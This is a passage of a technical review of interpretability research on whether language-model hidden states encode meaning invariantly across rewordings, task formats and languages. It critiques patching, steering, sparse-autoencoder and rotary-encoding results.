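|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Rewording | 0.034–0.052 | 0.040 |
| Invariant | Meaning-changing variant, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.360 |
| Invariant | Sentence from another group | 0.974–0.991 | 0.986–0.988 |
| Complement | Rewording | 0.118–0.149 | 0.138 |
| Complement | Meaning-changing variant, same group | 0.109–0.138 | 0.114 |
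| Complement | Sentence from another group | 0.014–0.105 | 0.072–0.079 |

For the invariant component, a rewording changes the output very little, a variant with a different meaning changes it about nine times as much, and a sentence from another group changes it most. Dasgupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the component has a causal role in representing meaning.

But the method selected these directions because rewording barely moves the state along them. Swapping in a rewording's invariant component is therefore a small edit, which usually has a small effect. In the two-axis example, the typical displacement along the chosen axis is 1 for a rewording and 3 for a change of meaning. For small edits, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length. A network that was equally sensitive to every direction would therefore show about nine times as much KL divergence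 for a change of meaning as for a rewording, even if it didn't use this axis for meaning in any special way.

In the nine models the factor is between 8 and 10. To produce that factor, held-out changes of meaning would only have to move the invariant component about three times as far as held-out rewordings do. Dasgupta and colleagues don't report these distances. They tested different numbers of directions, compared the last token with an average over tokens, and computed confidence intervals by resampling the 1,400 groups. They also compared their method with PCA and a contrastive version of PCA, but on nuisance energy and on identifying which model produced a state. None of these controls makes the two kinds of edit equally long or replaces the invariant subspace with a random one of the same size.

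The small effect of rewordings is still evidence about stability, because the donors were held out. Ten rewordings were enough to find a component that can be swapped for the one from a new rewording of the same question with little effect. This supports a local claim of invariance, but it doesn't show that later layers treat the component differently from any other part of the state.

The effect sizes are also uncertain. At layer 3 of Mistral, one appendix gives a mean KL of 0.18 for swaps of the invariant component, and another gives 0.0018 for donors with a different meaning. The first doesn't specify its donors, so a difference in donors might explain some of the hundredfold gap.

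Another experiment used 200 reasoning problems. In one, the question is which country Maya lives in. The anchor states that she lives in Brookfield and that Brookfield is in Canada, while the meaning-changing version puts Brookfield in France. Swapping the invariant component gave a KL divergence from the original output of between 0.35 and 0.39, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the complement. This shows only that the answer distribution changed, so an obvious next step would be to check whether the model now answers "France".

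### Meaning in the complement

Replacing the complement with a rewording's complement affects Llama's output more than three times as much as replacing the invariant component (0.138 compared with 0.040). Donors with a different meaning have about the same effect as rewordings. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the complement probably mixes surface form with leftover meaning, and that their method concentrates meaning in the invariant component without separating it completely.

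Surface form alone could explain the effect of the rewordings. For example, "Identify the language that serves as the official one in France" is a command ending in a full stop, so the words likely to follow it differ from those likely to follow a question. Surface form explains the effect of the meaning-changing donors less well, because half of them keep most of the anchor's wording but the average effect is almost as large. Some meaning therefore probably remains in the complement.

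When wording and meaning affect the same directions, removing everything that wording affects can also remove part of the meaning. Suppose a change of meaning moves the state by (1, 1) and a rewording moves it by (0, 1). The only direction unaffected by the rewording is (1, 0). Projecting the change of meaning onto it keeps (1, 0) and discards (0, 1), which is half of the squared length.

One result in the table doesn't fit this explanation well. In Llama, a donor from another group differs in both wording and meaning, yet it has less effect through the complement than a rewording of the same question. The paper doesn't explain why.

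### From a subspace to particular axes

Different sets of axes can span the same subspace. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, and so do (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Projecting onto the plane gives the same result with either pair, so the contrastive method can't determine which individual directions inside its subspace are meaningful.

We can choose between the pairs of axes by counting how many non-zero numbers each needs to describe a change of meaning. Suppose that changing the country in a sentence moves the state by (3, 0), and that changing the year moves it by (0, 2). Each change needs one non-zero number with the first pair of axes but two with the second, where the country change becomes (1.8, −2.4) and the year change becomes (1.6, 1.2). If most changes of meaning have short descriptions in one set of axes, that set is a natural choice. *Invariant Atoms*,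 from the same laboratory at the University of Nebraska Omaha, turns this idea into a training procedure.

The procedure learns 256 directions, called atoms, which form the columns of a matrix A and are the same for every anchor. For each meaning-changing displacement, a linear encoder computes 256 coefficients and keeps the 32 largest in magnitude. The weighted sum of those atoms should then reproduce the displacement. Apart from scaling factors, training minimises

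‖Δz_sc − Aα‖² + p‖AᵀΔz_sp‖² + q‖AᵀA − I‖²,

where α contains the retained coefficients and p and q are fixed weights. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of changes in meaning. The second penalises atoms for responding to rewordings, and the third keeps them close to perpendicular and of length one.

The training data again has 1,400 groups, but with 64,093 sentences, eight styles of rewording and seven kinds of meaning change. Mistral-7B wrote the variants. To evaluate the atoms on held-out variants in seven models, *Invariant Atoms* uses a selectivity score, the average squared response to changes of meaning divided by the average squared response to rewordings of the same anchor:

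| Directions | Selectivity across seven models |
|---|---|
| 256 random perpendicular directions | 0.57–0.86 |
| PCA on meaning-changing displacements | 0.58–0.93 |
| Atoms trained only to reconstruct | 0.58–1.02 |
| Atoms trained with the full objective | 1.05–2.05 |

The first row indicates that rewordings in this data move the hidden state further than changes of meaning do. Training only for reconstruction hardly changes this, so most of the improvement comes from the penalty on rewordings.

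The 32 atoms account for only about half of the displacement's squared length, since the reconstruction error is roughly 70 percent as long as the displacement. Selectivity also depends strongly on the kind of change. In the four models with detailed results, it is 1.7 to 4.8 for negation but only 0.49 to 0.58 for replacing one entity with another. When "Describe the conservation of dolphins" becomes "Describe the conservation of whales", the atoms typically respond less than they do to a rewording. This is a serious gap because two factual questions often differ only in a name.

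A retrieval test comes closer to the formal definition of an invariant. It computes the 256 atom readings for each anchor and for held-out rewordings, then checks whether each rewording is nearest to its own anchor. This holds in 29 to 46 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 29 percent for PCA. The full hidden state does better than the atoms in five of the seven models. If rewording changed the readings by at most ε and different anchors were more than 4ε apart, every rewording would be nearest to its own anchor. Some anchors are about the same topic, which makes the task difficult, but the atoms clearly don't satisfy this worst-case condition, even though they respond less to wording on average.

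Whether the axes are really preferred is a separate question. Five training runs per model, with different random seeds, produced similar subspaces. The average cosine similarity between matched atoms was 0.66 to 0.77, compared with about 0.05 for random directions. However, only 24 to 47 percent of the atoms had a match above 0.9, and all five runs started from the same PCA directions, so runs with independent starting points might agree less.

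### Interventions with a size control

*Invariant Atoms* includes a control that tests whether the output moves in the right direction, which the KL values in the swap experiments did not. For about 450 pairs of an anchor and a meaning-changing variant, it adds the reconstructed displacement to the anchor's state or subtracts it from the variant's. It then measures the share of the KL divergence from the other sentence's output that this removes. A score of 1 means the new output matches the target, and 0 means it is no closer.

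The median ranges from 0.07 to 0.29, depending on the model and whether the experiment adds or subtracts. Edits of equal length that use inactive atoms score between −0.007 and 0.005. Using the right atoms with shuffled coefficients and random signs doesn't help either, so length alone can't explain the effect.

The controls don't rule out that the active edit works because it approximates the actual difference between the two states. Adding the entire difference would give the anchor the variant's last-token state, which should move the anchor's prediction towards the variant's, whatever atoms one uses to describe the difference. PCA reconstructs the displacements almost as accurately as the atoms do. A PCA edit of the same length would show whether training against rewordings matters for the effect, but the experiment doesn't include one.

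### Rewording styles left out of training

A readout might ignore only the styles of rewording that it saw in training. To test this, *Invariant Atoms* retrains the atoms with two of the eight styles left out and measures selectivity on those two. Here are the results for three choices of styles:

| Styles left out | Llama: trained styles → left-out styles | DeepSeek: trained styles → left-out styles | Selectivity retained, seven models |
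|---|---|---|---|
| Question, passive | 2.63 → 3.32 | 1.57 → 1.86 | 106–130% |
| Casual, technical | 2.80 → 2.37 | 1.58 → 1.47 | 81–93% |
| Simplified, verbose | 3.01 → 1.88 | 1.69 → 1.13 | 60–68% |

Atoms trained without passive or question rewordings are at least as invariant to them as to the styles used in training. Transfer is weakest for simplified and verbose rewordings, where selectivity falls by 32 to 40 percent, depending on the model. This is plausibly because simplifying a sentence removes details and a verbose version adds some, which may change the meaning slightly.

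All the scores stay above 1, which *Invariant Atoms* treats as the threshold for selectivity. But the threshold is less meaningful when there are few rewordings per anchor, because sampling noise can raise the score. Suppose that for each of two anchors, the response to a change of meaning is 2 and the average response to rewordings is also 2, giving a score of 1. If small samples give averages of 1 and 3 instead, the score becomes the mean of 2/1 and 2/3, about 1.33, although the overall average is still 2. Two styles provide fewer rewordings than six, which may inflate the scores for the left-out styles. The results table has no random directions for comparison.

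On a separate set of 210 sentence pairs, even random directions score above 1. In Qwen, the atoms score 1.61 and random directions 1.32. In Mistral, the atoms score 1.68 and random directions 1.54. The atoms' lead is much smaller here than on the main data set.

Selectivity also depends on which model wrote the rewordings. Atoms trained on rewordings by Mistral lost no selectivity on rewordings by Qwen. Atoms trained on Qwen's rewordings kept only 31 to 68 percent of their selectivity when tested on Mistral's, though their scores stayed above 1. A transformation family such as "all paraphrases" therefore includes sets of rewordings that differ considerably in difficulty.

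Selectivity also transfers to new anchors. After training on 1,116 groups, the atoms scored between 0.96 and 1.76 on the other 284, with only DeepSeek below 1. A second version of the method adjusts the strength of each atom to the anchor. This raised selectivity in all seven models on held-out variants of familiar anchors, but on new anchors it did worse than the fixed atoms in all seven. The adjustment seems partly specific to the training anchors.

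### Does a fixed reader require a fixed encoding?

These methods find stable directions by searching for them. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's architecture makes such directions necessary. Attention heads and the last layer read hidden states through fixed matrices. The matrices are the same for every text, so the argument is that the information they read must also have the same form in every text. It has four steps:

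1. A feature, such as the country that a text is about, has the same value in many contexts.
2. Some component reads the feature linearly. There are weights w such that w · h(c) depends only on the value of the feature, for every context c.
3. If two contexts share a value, then w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0, so their states differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
4. The part of the state that is relevant to the feature therefore lies in a subspace that depends on the feature and the reader, but not on the context.

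The third step is correct, but it constrains the states very little. With w = (1, 0), the states (3, 5) and (3, −2) both give a reading of 3, as does any other state whose first entry is 3. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge this in their proof.

It matters because a feature's encoding includes how the state changes when the feature changes. Here are invented states for two phrasings of a sentence about a country:

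| | France | Spain | Change from France to Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing | (3, 5) | (4, 7) | (1, 2) |
| Second phrasing | (3, −2) | (4, −6) | (1, −4) |

The reader gets 3 for France and 4 for Spain in both phrasings, so its reading is exactly invariant under this rewording. But the two changes have a cosine similarity of −0.76, so they point in largely opposite directions. The same reader can therefore work for both phrasings even when the encoding differs between them.

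The difference matters for interventions. Adding the first phrasing's change, (1, 2), to the second phrasing's state for France gives (4, 0). This reader gets the value for Spain, but a component that reads the second entry gets 0, a value the model would never have produced for this phrasing, instead of −6.

The split into a relevant and an irrelevant part is also not unique, contrary to the proof. For example, (3, 5) can be split into (3, 0) and (0, 5), or into (3, 1) and (0, 4). In both cases, the relevant part has a reading of 3 and the remainder is perpendicular to w. The subspace is a line by definition if the relevant part must lie along w, but it could otherwise be the whole plane.

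A more basic problem is that the second step assumes the invariant a researcher would want to establish, which is that the reading is the same in every context with the same feature value. Exact equality across a wide range of rewordings is also implausible, given the result that different texts almost surely have different states. The assumption would therefore need a tolerance.

The argument is stronger if many components read the same feature. A second reader with weights (0, 1) that also had to give equal values for France would rule out the pair (3, 5) and (3, −2). Each independent reader removes one dimension along which the encoding can vary, and enough of them would fix it completely. How many components read a given feature, and whether they do so in all contexts, depends on the trained model, not the architecture alone.

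Saurez and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97. They replaced its linear last layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20 percent. With some random seeds, the number representations formed a circle, and the probe succeeded in those runs. So a model's answer doesn't have to be linearly readable unless the architecture requires it, as a linear last layer does. The experiment supports the claim about linear readability, but it doesn't test whether the encoding stays the same across contexts.

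Their tests on language models are more relevant to that. They compared each attention head's output for a class name with its average output for examples that don't mention the name. In 86 to 98 percent of Llama-3-8B's heads, depending on the data set, the class name was closer to examples of its own class than to those of other classes. Using only the directions of the class names, the best head sorted animals into six biological classes with 84 percent accuracy and sentences into six emotions with 52 percent. Choosing the best head for each task overstates how well a typical head would do. Still, a class name shares little wording with a description that avoids it, so the results suggest that the encoding is partly shared, which the theorem alone could not establish.

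## Invariance to task format and language: concept vectors and function vectors

The same task, such as giving the opposite of "big", can be posed as an open question, as a multiple-choice question or in French. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, examined whether language models represent a task the same way however it is posed. They found attention heads whose outputs are fairly stable across formats, but these were mostly not the heads with the largest effect on the answer.

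### Seven concepts in three formats

The study covers seven relational concepts, each a rule that maps one word to another: antonym (hot → cold), category (apple → fruit), cause and effect (rain → wet), synonym (big → large), translation (house → maison), past tense (run → ran) and plural (cat → cats). A prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new word. The model has to infer the rule from the examples (*in-context learning*).

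Each concept appears in open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice English prompts. There are 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format, or 1,050 in total. Opiełka and colleagues ran the prompts on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion. The transformation family T is the set of format changes, and the readout φ is the summed output of a few attention heads at the last token.

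### Two ways to choose attention heads

*Activation patching* ranks the larger Llama model's 5,120 attention heads by their effect on the answer. A clean prompt might be "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?". In the corrupted version, "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", the examples no longer follow a rule, so the model has little reason to answer "Dirty". The researchers run the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with that head's average output on clean prompts. If the probability of "Dirty" rises from 0.05 to 0.20, for example, the head's effect is 0.15. They calculate this effect for every head and average it over the data sets. The summed output of the top few heads is a *function vector*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024.

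*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, ignores the answer. It ranks heads by whether their outputs group the prompts by concept. Here are four shortened prompts from the conference poster by Opiełka and colleagues:

- A1 (antonym, open-ended): happy → sad, big → ?
- A2 (antonym, multiple choice): happy → (a) funny (b) sad, big → (a) small (b) smart
- C1 (category, open-ended): Rio → city, cat → ?
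- C2 (category, multiple choice): Rio → (a) state (b) city, cat → (a) animal (b) color

Suppose that a head gives these prompts the invented outputs in the second column. The other columns are the similarity matrix, which contains the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs:

| Prompt | Output | A1 | A2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
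| C1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| C2 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1 |

The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so only the six values below the diagonal matter. RSA compares them with the corresponding values in a second matrix, which has a 1 for pairs with the same concept (A1 with A2, and C1 with C2) and a 0 for the other four pairs. The head's score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of values, which is the ordinary correlation computed on their ranks, and here it is 0.89. The score is below 1 partly because the two multiple-choice prompts have a similarity of 0.36, so the outputs contain some information about the format. If the head swapped its outputs for A2 and C1, it would group the prompts by format and its score would be −0.22.

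With 1,050 prompts, each head's score depends on about 550,000 pairs. Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a *concept vector*.

### How stable the two kinds of vector are

In the larger Llama model, function vectors group by question type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 between vectors from prompts of the same type. Two function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors group by concept across all formats, but they also depend partly on format, since those from the same question type have an average similarity of 0.55.

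Multiple-choice function vectors still formed their own group when Opiełka and colleagues asked for the chosen word instead of a letter. This suggests that function vectors don't differ between formats only because multiple-choice answers are letters.

Changing the question type matters more here than changing the language. In their earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found that function vectors for the same concept group together across open-ended prompts in different languages, but not when multiple-choice prompts are included. Concept vectors are not invariant by that paper's definition, which allows no tolerance, because their average similarity for the same concept was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

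They also failed to find a stable representation for "previous" and "next". Prompts about these concepts instead clustered by familiar lists, such as weekdays, or by whether they used words or letters. An invariant for "antonym" therefore doesn't imply one for every concept that people find simple.

Function vectors from different formats can be nearly orthogonal and still have something in common. For instance, the invented states for the two phrasings of the question about France had a cosine similarity of −0.49, although their first two entries were equal. Opiełka and colleagues argue in an appendix that cosine similarity would detect a shared linear representation of the concept, so a lack of similarity implies that there is none. This doesn't follow if the format accounts for most of the vector's length. A more direct test would be to train a probe on function vectors from open-ended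 prompts and test it on those from multiple-choice prompts.

### Different heads, with some overlap

The two methods choose mostly different heads, although both sets lie in similar layers. This is the number of heads that appear in both rankings:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
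| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The two methods' highest-ranked heads clearly differ, but the separation is weaker further down the rankings. The smaller Llama model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about ten, but the actual sets share 28. In the larger model they share six, when about two would be expected by chance. Some of this extra overlap is expected because both methods favour the same layers.

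Patching within a single format might favour heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also inserted outputs from clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. In each of the six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

Inserting head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. This suggests that function vectors from the two formats share something useful even though they are nearly orthogonal. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 0.02, so the ranking of heads in that direction may mostly reflect noise.

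### Steering the answer to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts to compare what the vectors do. Each prompt contains three examples of a concept such as antonyms, two examples of translation from English into French, and a new word. Models usually continue with the translation. For the word "salty", the larger Llama model assigns a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the beginning of the French word, and 2 percent to the antonym "sweet".

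The researchers then add a multiple of an antonym vector to the last token's hidden state at one layer. The table lists the tokens whose probability rises most, in percentage points:

| Vector added | Taken from open-ended English | Taken from open-ended French | Taken from multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | "sweet" +56 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | "sweet" +49 | "sweet" +54 | "sweet" +35 |

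"Su" and "dou" are the first parts of French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts makes a French antonym more likely. In multiple-choice prompts every answer begins with an opening bracket, and the function vector from those prompts makes a bracket more likely even though this prompt has no options. The concept vector makes "sweet" more likely in all three cases.

Opiełka and colleagues describe function vectors as equivariant, because their effect changes with the format of the prompts they come from. Strict equivariance requires that one map turn the open-ended vector into the multiple-choice vector for every concept, which they don't test.

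Another experiment used Spanish words, with Spanish-to-English translation as the competing task. Concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vectors therefore seem to strengthen the task of finding an antonym, while the prompt determines the language of the answer.

Concept vectors hardly work when the prompt contains no examples of the concept, whereas function vectors can start a task without examples. Function vectors also usually have the larger effect when both kinds of vector come from prompts in the same format as the test. A component can therefore drive a model's behaviour without being invariant, and can have a larger effect than a more invariant component.

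### How much the selection guarantees

Concept vectors group prompts by concept better than function vectors do, but this comparison of similarity matrices is largely circular, because RSA selects the heads for concept vectors by how well they group prompts by concept. The comparison does show that some heads group prompts this way, which was not guaranteed, and that the heads with the largest patching effects are not among them.

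The steering experiments are better evidence against the objection, because they use new prompts and measure the model's answer, which played no role in choosing the heads. But some of these results also follow from the selection. Opiełka and colleagues report that concept vectors from different formats lead to more similar next-token distributions than function vectors do. If RSA has picked heads whose outputs barely change with the format, the vectors added are nearly the same each time, so the distributions have to be similar. But the selection doesn't guarantee that the shared effect is to make the correct word more likely.

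The "salty" example also comes from antonyms, the concept Opiełka and colleagues used to choose the strength of the intervention and the number of heads. The other six concepts are therefore a fairer test. On those, concept vectors kept a positive effect across formats more often than function vectors did, but not always.

### Removing the heads

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept-vector heads don't appear to drive behaviour in these tasks, because patching doesn't identify them. But patching only tests whether one head's output can restore performance on a disrupted task, so it could miss a head that contributes only in combination with others.

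In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads instead. The task was to complete abstract patterns. For example, the next word after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". They ranked heads by patching and by a version of RSA in which the pattern stays the same while the symbols and the question format change. Then they set more and more heads to zero in the order of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

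In all 17 models, removing concept-vector heads reduced performance more than removing random heads. The difference peaked at 20.7 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for function-vector heads, so concept-vector heads seem to matter for performance, though less than function-vector heads. Their exact contribution is uncertain because the peak came after removing 19.5 percent of all heads. In the larger Llama model that is about 1,000 heads, which probably include many function-vector heads. The random heads were also not matched by layer, although both kinds of head are concentrated in certain layers.

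Pinier and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the heads with human brain activity recorded while people solved the same kind of puzzle. A head's resemblance to the brain data was almost unrelated to its patching effect (average correlation 0.02). The correlation between resemblance and concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33 across models, so brain data are a poor guide to which heads are invariant.

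### Grammar across languages

Grammar is another test of invariance to language, because many languages mark the same distinctions with different words and endings. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages.

They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that approximate each hidden state h as

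h ≈ b + Σ f_i(h) v_i,

where b is a constant vector, the v_i are learned directions and only a few of the coefficients f_i(h) are non-zero for any given state. Researchers call each direction a *feature* and its coefficient the feature's activation. Inspecting the texts with the highest activations often suggests an interpretation, such as "plural noun".

At the middle layer, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French. They estimated which 32 features most influenced each probe and measured how many of these the languages shared. The overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set, reached 50 percent, or about 21 shared features for two sets of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

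Removing every feature that at least two languages shared reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61 percent, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues infer that a small set of very widely shared features accounts for most of the probes' success. But this result is partly due to their ranking, which orders features by how strongly they affect the probes as well as by how many languages share them.

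Probes are also classifiers that the researchers train themselves, so Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses the features when it translates. They set one feature, such as the one for past tense, to a multiple of its highest normal activation while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. For several concepts, this often changed the grammar of the translation as intended, usually without changing the other grammatical properties they tested. For other concepts, changing one feature often wasn't enough.

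This is good evidence that the languages share some directions, but it doesn't show that a feature's activation stays within a tolerance when a sentence is translated. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the activation separately for each concept and language, which suggests that the same activation value can have different effects. A weaker readout that only records whether the feature is active could still be invariant.

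The autoencoders were trained mostly on English, which is another source of uncertainty. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English poorly represent both the connections between languages and the rarer language-specific features. Poorly represented connections would make the overlap look too small, while poorly represented language-specific features would make it look too large. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that their autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but good reconstruction doesn't rule out either distortion.

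### Exchanging features between languages

A model can have similar features for two languages without using them in the same way. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore distinguishes features that are functionally interchangeable from those that are only geometrically similar. Researchers can test the difference by taking a feature from a prompt in one language and inserting it into a prompt in another.

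In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. The computation had three largely separable parts, for the operation (finding an antonym), the word it applies to ("small") and the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the correct language each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the correct language. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, and this threshold was similar in all three languages.

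The shared part of the computation differs somewhat across languages. Of 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features in all three. English also seems to be the default output, since the shared features for "large" often connect more directly to the English word than to its French or Chinese equivalents.

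The Anthropic team also measured how much the features active in a paragraph overlap with those active in its translation. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline, because some features, such as those for punctuation, are active in almost any text. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different scripts.

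### Does the shared part depend on English?

Most large models are trained on far more English than any other language, so the shared features could be English ones that other languages are translated into. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English from 20 to 90 percent. They also trained a model on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English.

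For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and converted the counts into shares p₁ to p₅. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5.

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, but a 4-layer model didn't. The model without English also had this pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6, so English isn't necessary for shared features to develop.

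Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a property of the architecture. The evidence for this is thin, because the models they trained have at most 178 million parameters and all use a similar design. The training data also had an effect, with the overlap between English features and those of other languages rising from 77 to 84 percent as the share of English increased.

The score is also a weak test of invariance. It measures whether a feature is active equally often in several languages, but not whether it is active for both a sentence and its translation, so a feature for commas could score close to 1. Anthropic's comparison of translated paragraphs is a better test, and exchanging features is better still because it tests their effect on the answer.

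### Features specific to one language

To answer in the right language, a model also needs information about which language that is. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that are active on 50 to 100 percent of the tokens in one language. Setting these to zero and adding another language's features moved the corresponding word in that language much higher in the model's ranking of next tokens. They typically had to change more features or try different strengths to make it the top prediction.

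The number of such features depends on the definition. *LangFIR* (2026) starts with features consistently active on text in one language, then discards those also active on random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually leaves fewer than five features per language, and English has the fewest. The paper suggests that general concepts may be entangled with English in such models, which would make purely English features hard to isolate.

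The location of language-specific features is less settled. Most studies report them mainly in the first and last layers, and the experiments by Anthropic and by Harrasse and colleagues are consistent with this. But *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives the answer "Everywhere" in its full title, although it started from the expectation that languages would overlap more in the middle layers. A middle layer can contain both shared and language-specific features, so a readout of the shared features could be invariant under translation even though the rest of the state still identifies the language.

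## Relations that stay fixed while the states change

A concept vector or a grammatical feature is read from a single prompt. A readout can also take several hidden states and return a relation among them, which may stay the same even if every state changes. For example, adding the same vector to states p and q leaves their difference, p − q, unchanged. In language models, one relation of this kind is exact by design, while others result from training and hold only approximately.

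### Rotary position encoding

An attention head's score depends on a query at one position and a key at the same or an earlier position. To make the score sensitive to word order, many models use *rotary position encoding*, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before the head takes their dot product. The LLaMA and Pythia models that Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* use it.

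In two dimensions, let R(α) be a rotation by the angle α, and let θ be the angle per position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score is

(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R(mθ)ᵀ R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k.

The first step writes the dot product as a matrix product. The second step uses the fact that the transpose of a rotation undoes it, so R(mθ)ᵀ = R(−mθ), and the fact that the angles of successive rotations add. The result depends on m and n only through their difference.

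Here is a check with q = (2, 1), k = (3, 1) and θ = 30 degrees:

| | Positions of query and key | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 and 1 | (−1, 2) | (2.098, 2.366) | 2.634 |
| Both shifted by ten | 13 and 11 | (1.232, 1.866) | (3.098, −0.634) | 2.634 |
| Only the key moved | 3 and 2 | (−1, 2) | (0.634, 3.098) | 5.562 |

Shifting both positions by ten changes all four entries but not the score. The two vectors are equivariant, since the shift rotates each by 300 degrees, and the score is invariant. Moving only the key changes the score, so the invariance holds only for a joint shift. A real head divides its queries and keys into many pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own speed. Its score is a sum of terms like the one above, so it also depends only on the distance.

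Suppose we number the tokens of a ten-token text from 11 to 20 instead of 1 to 10. The first layer starts from the same vectors and computes the same scores, so the attention weights are the same. Rotary encoding doesn't rotate the value vectors, and the feedforward network doesn't use positions, so the second layer starts from the same states. The same argument applies to every later layer, so in exact arithmetic, renumbering leaves every hidden state unchanged. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which is about different texts.

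Adding ten tokens in front of the text also shifts its positions by ten, but every original token can then attend to ten more tokens. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is (0.5, 0.5). If we add a token in front with the same attention score and the value (3, 0), each original weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the output becomes (1.33, 0.33).

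In the first layer, the scores among the original tokens stay the same, as does the ratio between any two of their weights. From the second layer on, the queries and keys come from changed vectors, so even the scores can change. Rotary encoding therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same answer when someone puts an irrelevant sentence in front of a question.

### Which name belongs with which city

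The sentence "Ann lives in Rome, Bob lives in Oslo" contains two names and two cities, and the model has to keep track of which belong together. It can't have learned these facts in training, so the hidden states must contain the pairing. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, the model adds a tag to each state, which they call a binding ID vector. The states for the k-th name e and the k-th attribute a are

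f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The tags b_E(k) and b_A(k) depend on the place in the list but not on the name or city. Ann and Rome get the first pair of tags, and Bob and Oslo get the second. To answer where Bob lives, the model selects the city whose tag matches Bob's. This match is the relation that should stay fixed.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the account mainly on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. For example, they told the model that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. In their interventions, they changed the stored states at selected tokens in all layers and left the other tokens' states unchanged.

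One intervention replaced a state with one from another text. For example, the original text might place Ann in Rome and Bob in Oslo, while the other text lists Cairo first. If the state for Cairo replaces the state for Rome, the account predicts that the model will place Ann in Cairo and leave Bob in Oslo. The results fit this prediction.

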